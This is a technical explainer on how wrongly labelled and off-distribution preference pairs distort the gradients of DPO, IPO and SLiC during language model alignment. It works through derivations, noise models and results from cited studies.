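# Noisy and Off-Distribution Preference Data: How They Distort Preference Optimisation and What to Do About It

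## How preference optimisation turns a comparison into a gradient

Preference optimisation is a stage of language model training that comes after pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a large body of text, and usually after supervised fine-tuning, in which it learns to imitate good answers to instructions. In preference optimisation, the model learns from comparisons, each made up of two responses to one prompt with the better one marked. The marks come from human annotators or from another model acting as judge. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) puts the share of wrongly marked pairs at 20 to 40% of those in use, counting a mark as wrong if it disagrees with a better authority, such as a domain expert. The responses are also often a poor fit for the model being trained, because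 developers reuse pairs that someone else collected from other models. Both faults affect the model through the gradient of the training loss.

### From pairs to a policy

A preference pair consists of a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$ (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). In Reddit TL;DR, a dataset used in much of the early work, the prompt is a forum post and the responses are two summaries of it. The policy, $\pi$, is the model being trained, treated here as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is a frozen copy of the policy, usually from before preference training.

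To learn from comparisons one needs an assumption about how they come about. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every response a hidden reward $r$, a single number, and makes the probability of preferring one response the logistic function of the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

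If two responses have the same reward, people pick each one 50% of the time. They pick the response with the higher reward 73% of the time when the difference is 1, and 95% of the time when it is 3. These probabilities depend only on the difference, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them.

The Bradley-Terry assumption is stronger than it looks. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition, which is that for any three responses A, B and C, the log-odds of A over B, of B over C and of C over A must sum to zero. Circular preferences violate this condition, but consistently ranked ones can too. If people prefer A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If the true figure is 75%, no set of rewards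 fits these preferences, however large the network that computes the rewards.

The older route from pairs to a policy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a reward model $r_\phi$, a network that gives each response a score, by minimising $-\log \sigma(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l))$ over the pairs. The policy then writes responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the expected score, less a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

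$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The KL divergence here is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and β sets the price of drifting.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) reaches a policy without a separate reward model and without sampling during training. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the penalised objective has a known optimum:

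$$\pi_r(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The best policy is the reference model with each response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible response, so it is far too expensive to compute. But one can take logarithms and solve for the reward, which gives $r(x,y) = \beta\big[\log \pi_r(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) + \log Z(x)\big]$, and since Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that depends on the policy directly:

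$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma(\Delta), \qquad \Delta = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]$$

averaged over the pairs. Δ is the margin, and it plays the part that the difference in reward plays for a reward model.

In theory, RLHF and DPO end at the same policy. *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) explains why their policies can differ in practice. Suppose that every label for a pair favours the same response, as must happen when there is only one label. The observed preference is then 100%, which Bradley-Terry can match only with an infinite difference in reward, and the optimal policy gives the rejected response zero probability whatever the value of β. The true preference may be much weaker.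 If it is 80%, three independent annotators will all pick the favoured response about half the time. In RLHF, the reward model tends to underfit such data, which keeps the policy near the reference model. DPO lacks this protection because it has no separate reward model.

### The margin and the gradient

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, so it can shift by tens of units in training. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and to 0.5 for TL;DR. With β at 0.1, a policy that has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected one by 15 has a margin of 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2. If the policy has instead lowered the two log-probabilities by 10 and 30 respectively, the margin is 0.1 × (−10 + 30), which is also 2. As Wills and colleagues stress, a positive margin means only that the ratio of the chosen response's probability to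 the rejected one's has risen relative to the reference model. Both responses may have become less likely, and the rejected one may still be more likely than the chosen one.

The gradient takes three steps. Differentiate the loss with respect to the margin, using $\sigma' = \sigma(1-\sigma)$ and $1-\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(-\Delta)$:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \Delta} = -\frac{\sigma'(\Delta)}{\sigma(\Delta)} = -\sigma(-\Delta)$$

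Then differentiate the margin with respect to the policy's parameters θ. The reference model does not change, so its terms drop out:

$$\nabla_\theta \Delta = \beta\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

Multiply the two:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\; \sigma(-\Delta)\; \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_l \mid x)\big]$$

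(Anyone checking this against the paper should use its main text. The derivation in the appendix swaps chosen and rejected at the outset and so ends with σ(Δ) as the weight, which is backwards.)

Each training step moves against the gradient, so the bracketed term pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected response down. β scales this update. It also appears in Δ, so a larger β makes the update shrink after a smaller change in the policy. The factor σ(−Δ) is the pair weight, which falls as the policy fits the label better. At Δ = −3, where the policy has moved strongly against the label, the weight is 0.953. It is 0.5 at Δ = 0 and 0.119 at Δ = 2. A policy that starts as a copy of the reference model has a margin of zero on every pair, so all pairs have the same weight at the first step, whether their labels are right or wrong.

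The reference model appears in the gradient only through this weight, so without the weight nothing keeps the policy near its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues tried roughly this, training a model to raise the log-probability of chosen responses and lower that of rejected ones. On TL;DR, it produced summaries that repeated the word "when" line after line.

Reward models learn by the same rule. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) writes both losses as one function of Δ, with the reward model's score difference replacing the log-ratios. Under both losses, the pairs where the model disagrees most strongly with the label get the largest weight, and these often include mislabelled pairs.

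### One family of losses

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) writes DPO and several related losses as $f(\Delta)$, with the same margin $\Delta$ but a different function $f$ for each. The gradient is always $f'(\Delta)$ times β times the same bracket, and $-f'(\Delta)$ is the pair weight. The only requirements on $f$ are that it is convex and that it slopes downwards at zero, so that training begins by pushing in the direction of the label. DPO uses the logistic function $\log(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed to stop the runaway margins described above, uses the square $(\Delta-1)^2$. Sequence Likelihood Calibration (SLiC) uses the hinge $\max(0, 1-\Delta)$.

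| Margin Δ | DPO weight, σ(−Δ) | IPO weight, 2(1 − Δ) | SLiC weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 8 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.119 | −2 | 0 |

The absolute sizes mean little because β and the learning rate rescale them, but the shapes differ a good deal. DPO's weight never exceeds 1 and never reaches zero, so a pair that the policy already fits still contributes a small gradient. SLiC's push is constant until the margin reaches its target and then stops. IPO's push grows without limit in proportion to the distance from the target, and past the target it changes sign and moves the margin back. The gradients in *3D-Properties* (2024) show the same contrast between IPO and SLiC.

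SLiC as defined in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) has no reference model in its hinge and adds a supervised term that raises the probability of a target response, so it belongs to the family only in the modified form that Tang and colleagues use. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) sets IPO's target at ½ instead of 1, which is equivalent to using a different β. IPO's target is a fixed distance above the reference model's log-ratio. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that when the reference model's log-probability for the rejected response exceeds that for the chosen response by more than this distance, a policy with zero loss still gives the rejected response the higher probability.

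The choice of $f$ may matter less than the table suggests. In experiments by Tang and colleagues, the variants reached similar trade-offs between performance and distance from the reference model when each used its own best β.

### Wrong labels and foreign responses

A preference pair can have two unrelated problems. Its label may mark the worse response as preferred, or its responses may be off-distribution, meaning that the policy gives them very low probability. For example, a correctly labelled pair might contain two polished summaries from a much larger model that the policy would hardly ever write. In the gradient, a wrong label swaps the two terms in the bracket, whereas an off-distribution response leaves the signs unchanged but changes which log-probabilities the update acts on. Relabelling therefore fixes only the first problem.

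A label is wrong relative to some standard of quality and stays wrong throughout training, whereas a response is off-distribution relative to the policy, which changes during training. Practitioners therefore distinguish on-policy data, written by the current policy or a recent checkpoint of it, from off-policy data, written by people or another model. Off-policy responses are often off-distribution, but not always, since two similar models may write similar things. The recipe of Rafailov and colleagues samples both responses from the reference model. They recognised that most users would take a public dataset instead, and when the model that generated it is unavailable, they advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses to narrow the gap between the two models.

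The literature loosely calls all of this "out-of-distribution", a term with several meanings. Zhao and colleagues apply it to training responses written by other models. They suspect these responses made their model's summaries grow longer and longer when they trained directly on human-feedback pairs. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, by contrast, apply it to the policy's own samples, which differ from the older data used to train the reward model. The term can also refer to prompts, as when the preference pairs concern forum posts but users want help with code.

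Annotators can also differ from the eventual users. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference probability as an average over the humans one might ask, so it depends on the population. A label that accurately records one group's taste may therefore be wrong for another's. This case doesn't fit neatly under either of the two faults, because the label is accurate for the annotators but trains the model away from what its users prefer. Sometimes "out-of-distribution" describes only the test set. Rafailov and colleagues use it this way when they ask how a trained policy generalises, which is a separate question from whether the training pairs suited the policy. A paper that reports robustness "out of distribution" may have tested any one of these cases.

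### Three models of label noise

To study wrong labels, researchers have to produce them, and how they do so assumes something about where errors come from. Gao and colleagues use three methods, all of which start from a gold reward, in their case the score of an 11-billion-parameter model that stands in for the truth.

Random flips are the simplest kind of label noise. Each label is flipped with the same probability η, regardless of the pair. If $p^*$ is the clean preference probability, the noisy one is $(1-\eta)\,p^* + \eta\,(1-p^*)$. This models slips and careless clicks, and Im and Li call such data ε-mislabelled.

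In the stochastic model, errors are more likely when the two responses are closer in quality. The annotator picks the better one with probability $\sigma(\text{gap}/\gamma)$, where the gap is the difference in gold reward and γ is a temperature. At γ = 1, the label is wrong 38% of the time for a gap of 0.5 and 5% of the time for a gap of 3. Im and Li use the same form and call the resulting data ω-uncertain.

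The last model is a noisy scorer. A reward model or an AI judge scores each response as its true reward plus a random error from a normal distribution with standard deviation δ, and the response with the higher score is labelled as preferred. Close pairs are again mislabelled most often, because a small error is enough to reverse them. With δ = 1, the error rate is about 36% at a gap of 0.5 and under 2% at a gap of 3. Gao and colleagues use the stochastic model to represent uncertainty in human judgement and the noisy scorer to represent a machine's failure to approximate that judgement. They say real datasets probably contain all three kinds of noise, though their experiments apply one at a time.

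At γ = 1 the stochastic model is Bradley-Terry, so the assumption behind DPO already includes many "wrong" labels. In the calibration of Gao and colleagues, γ = 1 falls between the settings for 20% and 25% noise on TL;DR, and between those for 25% and 30% on Anthropic-Helpful, a dialogue dataset. Given enough data, a Bradley-Terry fit can still recover the rewards from such labels, because the frequency of disagreement indicates the size of each reward gap.

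Randomly flipping labels can produce preference data that no set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits. If three responses are spaced 2 apart in reward and 20% of the labels are flipped, the log-odds between neighbours drop from 2 to about 0.99, and those between the best and the worst drop from 4 to about 1.32. Under Bradley-Terry, the log-odds between the best and the worst would be the sum of the two neighbouring log-odds, about 1.97.

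## What a wrong label does to the update

Random flips are the easiest errors to analyse. Take a group of pairs to which the policy gives the same margin, and let Δ measure that margin towards the response that is really better, whatever the label says. A correctly labelled pair has the weight σ(−Δ) and pushes Δ up. In a flipped pair the chosen and rejected responses have changed places, so the margin under its own label is −Δ. Its weight is σ(Δ), and it pushes Δ down. With a noise rate of η, the average push towards the better response is

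$$(1-\eta)\,\sigma(-\Delta) - \eta\,\sigma(\Delta) = \sigma(-\Delta) - \eta$$

The two sides are equal because σ(Δ) and σ(−Δ) sum to one. Random flips therefore subtract the same amount, here 0.2, from the average push throughout training. At the start, when σ(−Δ) is 0.5, most of the push remains. Later, when σ(−Δ) has shrunk, the subtraction can cancel the push entirely.

### The cost in extra pairs

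At Δ = 0 the average push is ½ − η, which is the clean value multiplied by 1 − 2η. It falls to 60% of the clean value at η = 0.2 and to 20% at η = 0.4. The gradients of single pairs don't shrink, because every pair starts with a weight of 0.5, so the random part of the update stays about as large while the useful part gets smaller. The random part of an average over n pairs falls in proportion to 1/√n, so restoring the clean ratio of useful to random takes about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs. That is 1.6 times as many at η = 0.1, 2.8 times at 0.2, 6.3 times at 0.3 and 25 times at 0.4.

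Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor in a different way in *Provably Robust DPO*. They study a corrected form of DPO that is given the noise rate, using a simplified policy in which only the last layer learns. The corrected form needs roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times as much data to guarantee the same result as plain DPO on clean labels. The factor also appears in Im and Li's theorem on training for a limited number of steps. These results describe how the data requirement scales with the noise rate. If a dataset is much larger than the task needs, flipping 20% of its labels may do little visible harm.

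Noise added in an experiment combines with the noise already in the dataset. Im and Li cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, are wrong. If 25% were wrong at random and an experimenter flipped another 20% at random, the total would be 35%, because some flips would correct labels that were already wrong. The useful push at Δ = 0 would be 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 of its clean value. An experiment meant to compare clean labels with 20% noise would therefore compare 25% noise with 35%.

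The weaker push shows up in training. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train GPT-2-large, a small, older model, to write positive film reviews. With 10% or 30% of the pairs flipped, the policy moved away from the reference model more slowly over one pass through the data. One would expect this, since the formula gives an initial push of 80% of the clean value at the first rate and 40% at the second.

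### Where learning stops

The average push reaches zero when σ(−Δ) = η, that is, at

$$\Delta = \log\frac{1-\eta}{\eta}$$

This stopping margin is 2.20 at η = 0.1, 1.39 at 0.2, 0.85 at 0.3 and 0.41 at 0.4. The same margin follows from the optimum that Wang and colleagues derive for DPO on noisy labels, assuming the better response would always win under clean labels. The margin is positive whenever η is below one half, so the policy still shifts towards the better response, but not as far. With β at 0.1, learning under 20% noise stops once the better response has gained 13.9 in log-probability over the worse one, relative to the reference model, and under 40% noise it stops at 4.1.

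A smaller β increases the change in log-probability, Δ/β, and so can restore the distance lost to wrong labels. But Wu and colleagues found that it did not bring a policy trained with 40% flips up to the level of clean training. A likely reason is that a smaller β magnifies the errors in the fitted margins by the same factor as the margins themselves.

Real preferences are seldom unanimous, and flips distort clear-cut ones the most. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proves that flips move the preference probability at DPO's optimum by 2η|P* − ½|, where P* is the true probability of preferring one response to the other. At η = 0.2, a true preference of 99% becomes 79%, one of 60% becomes 56%, and a tie is unchanged. The margins for the first two fall from 4.60 to 1.35 and from 0.41 to 0.24. The policy therefore learns less about how much worse a serious mistake is than a slightly weaker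 answer.

### How flipped pairs come to dominate

The average push hides how much of the gradient comes from wrong labels. As the policy improves, the pairs that disagree with it most, and so weigh most, are increasingly the flipped ones. At η = 0.2:

| Margin Δ towards the better response | Weight of a correct pair | Weight of a flipped pair | Flipped pairs' share of total weight | Average push |
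|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 20% | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 40% | 0.07 |
| 1.39 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 50% | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 65% | −0.08 |

A flipped pair has $e^{\Delta}$ times the weight of a correct one, so its relative influence grows quickly as the policy learns the correct preference. At the stopping margin, the correct and flipped pairs have equal total weight and their updates cancel. The margin for a group of pairs can still rise past that point, for instance because of updates on related pairs, and the group's average update then lowers it.

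The updates don't shrink to zero at the stopping margin. The average weight there is still 0.32, compared with 0.5 at the start, and half of the total weight pushes in each direction. Any particular batch will contain a few too many correct or flipped pairs, so the policy keeps moving more or less at random. Someone who watches only the size of the gradient could mistake this for learning. How concentrated the gradient becomes in real runs has to be measured.

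### When the policy memorises labels

All of this assumes that the policy applies one margin across similar pairs, so that correct and flipped pairs act on the same quantity. But in most datasets, a flipped pair usually has a different prompt and responses from the correct pairs. It cancels a correct pair only to the extent that the two share a feature the network can use, such as the better response answering the question.

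The margin under the label can be split into a shared part, s, which favours the better response, and a part specific to each pair, m, which favours whichever response the label favours. The margin is then m + s for a correct pair and m − s for a flipped one. During the first pass through the data, the policy has not yet learned anything specific to each pair when it is trained on it, so m is near zero and the averages above are a fair description. On later passes, m can grow. With s = 1.39 and m = 3, the two margins are 4.39 and 1.61. The policy now fits every label, including the wrong ones, and on the flipped pairs it has shifted towards the worse response. Although only a fifth of the pairs are flipped, they carry about 77% of the small remaining weight, because s lowers their margin.

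The training loss roughly indicates which case applies. DPO's loss starts at 0.69. If every pair had the same margin, the average loss could not fall below 0.50 with 20% of the labels flipped at random, or below 0.67 with 40% flipped. A training loss well below the floor for the assumed flip rate means that the policy is fitting individual labels or that the data is cleaner than assumed.

Under DPO, a memorised margin can grow without limit, because the pair's weight never reaches zero and each further visit pushes the margin up again. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues warned of this for pairs with a single label. If that label is wrong, the policy's implied preference for the worse response approaches certainty. Disagreement among labels would prevent this, because five labels split four to one give a finite optimal margin of log 4, or about 1.39.

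"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" compares DPO and IPO on a toy problem with no prompt, three possible responses and one label per pair: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. After 18,000 training steps, DPO always chose a at every β tested, while IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as β rose. We can work out what one wrong label would do to DPO in this setup, and the result depends on which label is wrong. If the data says b beats a, DPO would end up always choosing b. If it says c beats b, DPO would still always choose a. If it says c beats a, the three labels would form a cycle, and the optimal policy would be the reference itself.

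In practice, the margin grows towards infinity slowly. If one pair's margin grows in proportion to its weight and nothing else interferes, reaching Δ = 10 takes about 145 times as long as reaching Δ = 5. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues therefore mention early stopping as a way to limit the overfitting. Early stopping relies on an old observation that neural networks learn the general pattern first and memorise exceptions later. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (2025) tries to identify when this shift happens. It reports that when a network starts to fit mislabelled examples, it also starts to forget much of its training data, and that this forgetting peaks and then declines.

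Networks don't always fit the correct labels before the wrong ones. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) reports the opposite for networks trained on arithmetic with some wrong answers. When every update was computed on the whole dataset, the networks memorised the wrong answers faster than they fitted the right ones in the first epochs, and the gap was wider when there were fewer errors. The proposed explanation is that a wrong label can produce a larger gradient per example. DPO also gives a flipped pair more weight than a correct one once the shared margin has grown. This difference in weight is likewise larger when there are fewer errors. At the stopping margin, a flipped pair has nine times the weight of a correct one at η = 0.1 and 1.5 times at η = 0.4.

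Memorising wrong labels need not ruin a model either. In experiments on pictures of cats and dogs with partly random labels, *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) found that all five network designs fitted every random label under one training set-up, while their test error stayed close to its lowest value. Neither the arithmetic nor the image experiments involved preference training, so the analogy is loose. A classifier can confine a memorised error to one picture, but a policy that memorises a flipped pair makes a worse response more likely relative to a better one. Because the policy generates text token by token, this change may also affect other responses that begin the same way.

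### Squared and hinge losses on a badly misranked pair

Much of the trouble so far comes from the shape of DPO's loss, and related losses behave differently under random flips. IPO's squared loss has an average push of 2(1 − 2η − Δ), which falls to zero when the margin Δ reaches 1 − 2η. SLiC's hinge loss has a constant average push of 1 − 2η until the margin reaches 1, and the margin stops there at any noise rate below one half.

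| Loss | Weight at Δ = −3, relative to Δ = 0 | Weight at Δ = −10, relative to Δ = 0 | Stopping margin at η = 0.2 | Stopping margin at η = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO (logistic) | 1.9 times | 2 times | 1.39 | 0.41 |
| IPO (squared) | 4 times | 11 times | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| SLiC (hinge) | 1 times | 1 times | 1 | 1 |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends IPO when the noise rate is unknown, on the grounds that mislabelled pairs have bounded influence under the squared loss. This is true of the final margin of a single memorised pair, which IPO holds at a fixed target, but not of the gradient, which is unbounded under IPO. The target can also be far from the reference. For two responses and a uniform reference, the formula of Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues gives the favoured response a final probability of 62% with β = 1, but 99% with β = 0.1.

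This matters mainly for outliers. With 20% noise, a flipped pair has 1.6 times its starting weight under either loss once training reaches that loss's stopping margin. IPO also keeps margins small, so extreme disagreements should be rarer, but when they occur, a few wrong labels can dominate a batch's update.

The hinge looks best in this comparison. It gives all misranked pairs the same weight, and no convex loss can give badly misranked pairs less weight than the others, because if $f$ is convex, the weight $-f'(\Delta)$ never rises as Δ rises. Some of the corrected losses are not convex and can do this. The hinge also has a drawback: because its stopping point is fixed, a pair that 51% of people would rank one way reaches the same margin, with enough data, as a pair on which 99% agree.

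Some evidence fits this ordering. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2-large on 10,000 pairs of film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, and scored the results with a sentiment classifier. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.90 for SLiC, 0.88 for DPO and 0.82 for IPO, against 0.99 for DPO on clean labels. They report the spread across generated reviews, not across training runs, so the gap between SLiC and DPO means little. DPO's reward fell from 0.93 at step 200 to 0.72 at step 400, then recovered to 0.88 by step 1,000. With 16 pairs per step, the policy had seen about 6,400 pairs by step 400, less than one full pass through the data, so memorisation of repeated pairs is unlikely to explain the drop.

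### Errors on close pairs

Under the stochastic model, in which errors gather on close pairs, a pair with a given gap in true reward has a noise rate of σ(−gap/γ). Putting this into the stopping formula gives Δ = gap/γ. Every margin shrinks by the same factor. Uniform flips on top of Bradley-Terry labels shrink large margins more than small ones:

| True reward gap | DPO's margin with plain Bradley-Terry labels (γ = 1) | With 20% uniform flips added | With more close-pair errors (γ = 2) |
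|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.22 | 1.50 |

With enough data, halving β would exactly undo the effect of γ = 2 on the policy. No choice of β undoes the uniform flips, because they shrink large margins proportionally more than small ones. A noisy scorer stretches large margins proportionally more. If the error on each score has a standard deviation of 1, a gap of 0.5 gives a margin of 0.57 and a gap of 3 gives a margin of 4.06.

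A wrong label on a close pair also does less direct harm, because the response it favours is nearly as good. This holds only if labels average out across similar pairs. If the policy memorises individual labels, a near-random label counts as much as an obvious one, and DPO will build up a large margin on a difference that hardly anyone cares about. *PLC-DPO* (2026) therefore treats each label as having one of three hidden states (correct, flipped or tied), on the view that a tie should not push the policy in either direction.

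Wrong labels are also hardest to spot in close pairs. Liang and colleagues give a formula for how near a policy must be to its optimum to guarantee that DPO's loss is higher on a flipped pair than on a correct one. With 30% label noise and true preferences of 60%, the policy's preference probabilities must be within 4 percentage points of their final values. With the same noise and true preferences of 95%, they can be up to 18 points away. A half-trained policy could meet the 18-point condition but probably not the 4-point one.

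### Consistent bias

Labels with random errors, whether uniform or concentrated on close pairs, still favour the better response on average, though by less than they should, and more data makes that average clearer. When the errors come from a consistent bias, more data makes the policy learn the bias more accurately. For example, if annotators prefer long answers, and length adds to the log-odds of being chosen in the same way that quality does, DPO's optimum includes both, so the policy learns the preference for length as if it were part of the reward.

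The stopping formula still works if one applies it to each kind of pair separately. For example, a quarter of the pairs in a dataset might have a short, good response and a long, padded one, and annotators might mislabel 70% of these pairs and 3.3% of the rest. The overall noise rate is 20%, the same as before, but in that quarter the stopping margin is log(0.3/0.7), or −0.85, so DPO trains the policy to favour the padded response. With uniform flips at 20%, the policy would have learned to favour the better response in every kind of pair. An overall noise rate is therefore of little use unless one also knows which pairs are mislabelled.

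Whether a bias turns into random error can depend on how the labels are collected. An annotator who favours whichever response comes first flips labels roughly at random if the order is shuffled, because the better response then comes first half the time. Shuffling doesn't randomise the errors from a bias towards longer responses, because a response has the same length in either position.

Bias also makes wrong labels harder to recognise. Once the policy has learned to prefer longer responses, for example, the biased labels agree with it and get little weight, while correct labels that favour short, good responses look like mistakes. This probably explains a result that Cho, Kim and Kim (2026) report in *Learning Where It Matters*. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's dialogue data, adding either random label flips or flips that made shorter responses seem better.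 When the length-dependent flips reached 20% or more, policies trained with Dr. DPO, a loss by Wu and colleagues that reduces the weight of pairs the policy fits badly, ranked fewer test pairs correctly than those trained with plain DPO. Giving less weight to pairs that disagree with the policy is a sensible defence against random flips, but when the policy has already learned a bias, this can discard the labels that would have corrected it.

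## What a response from outside the model's distribution does to the update

When a correctly labelled pair contains off-distribution responses, DPO still raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, but it can also shift probability onto text that nobody compared. This can happen because the loss constrains only a ratio, because derivatives behave oddly near zero probability, because lowering an unlikely token's probability mostly raises that of the most likely token, and because updates on two similar responses interfere with each other.

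### Probability that flows to neither response

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, and every pair compares A with B. A policy that gives them probabilities of 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.08, 0.02 and 0.90, because A is four times as likely as B in both. Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) prove a general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. If a policy minimises the loss, so does any policy obtained by multiplying the probabilities of all the compared responses by a common factor and spreading the remaining probability over the other responses in any way.

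In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) consider a reference model that gives responses A and B a probability of 0.5 each and response C zero. The data consists of one pair that prefers A to B. DPO's loss is lowest when B has zero probability, so a policy that gives A 0.1 and C 0.9 is optimal. RLHF cannot produce this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite when a policy gives any probability to a response that the reference model never produces. From this they conclude that every policy RLHF can produce from the same pairs also minimises DPO's loss, but that RLHF cannot produce every policy that does so.

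The second half of that conclusion depends on the probability being exactly zero. A softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities, gives every response a nonzero probability. Any policy that minimises DPO's loss is then also the RLHF optimum for some reward function that fits the pairs equally well, namely $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In practice, the two methods differ in which of the many solutions training finds. Unlike DPO, RLHF samples responses like C during training, scores them and penalises their drift from the reference model.

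A small calculation shows when C gains. Give each response its own logit (the score that goes into the softmax), so that DPO raises A's logit, lowers B's by the same amount and leaves C's alone. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the resulting change in each probability, assuming that updates to different logits don't interfere:

$$\text{change in } \pi(y_i) \;\propto\; \pi(y_i)\Big[w_i - \sum_j w_j\, \pi(y_j)\Big]$$

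Here $w_i$ is the net push on a response's logit. It is zero for C, so C gains whenever the sum is negative, which happens when the policy gives more probability to the responses being pushed down than to those being pushed up. A dataset with chosen responses from a stronger model and rejected ones from the policy itself fits this description. For example, A might start at 0.01, B at 0.50 and C at 0.49:

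| Shift in the logits of A (up) and B (down) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.47 |

At first, most of the probability B loses goes to C. A overtakes C only if training continues long enough, and label noise can stop it earlier. With 20% random flips, learning stops at a margin of 1.39. If β is 0.5, the logits of A and B have each shifted by 1.39 at that point, leaving C with 75% of the probability and A with 6%. If β is 0.1, they have each shifted by 6.9, and A has 95%. If A and B had started equally likely, C would never have gained probability.

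Real networks share parameters between responses, so C's logit moves too. Xu and colleagues trained small networks on a task with eight prompts and eight responses, where the preference pairs covered only some of the prompt-response combinations. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but the KL penalty kept the RLHF policy from exploiting this.

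Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show a similar flow of probability in a language model. They sampled 500 answers to "11 × 12 = ?" from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small open model, and built pairs from five correct and five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but it also raised the probability of the omitted answer. All these responses came from the model itself, so the problem can occur even with on-policy data.

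In the worst case, the probability goes to useless text. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B with DPO on correct and incorrect programs from CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems. The model had solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, but after one epoch of DPO it solved none and produced many meaningless snippets. The study did not isolate the cause, and a version trained on the model's own programs also did badly, so off-distribution responses are probably not the whole explanation.

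### The derivative near zero probability

*3D-Properties* looks for the cause in how the loss responds to each probability. Dividing the log-probability gradient by the probability itself gives

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi(y_w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \pi(y_l)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\pi(y_l)}$$

If the chosen response has a probability of 0.1 and the rejected one 0.0001, the derivative for the rejected response is 1,000 times as large as the one for the chosen response. As the rejected response becomes rarer, the pair weight σ(−Δ) shrinks only in proportion to $\pi(y_l)^\beta$. With β at 0.1, if the rejected response becomes another ten billion times less likely, the derivative for the chosen response becomes about ten times smaller and the one for the rejected response about a billion times larger.

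*3D-Properties* draws three conclusions. The probability of rejected responses drops drastically. Training then degrades into suppressing them and stops improving the chosen ones. Finally, the probability of the chosen responses also falls because they share many tokens with the rejected ones, and the lost probability disperses over responses that are not in the data.

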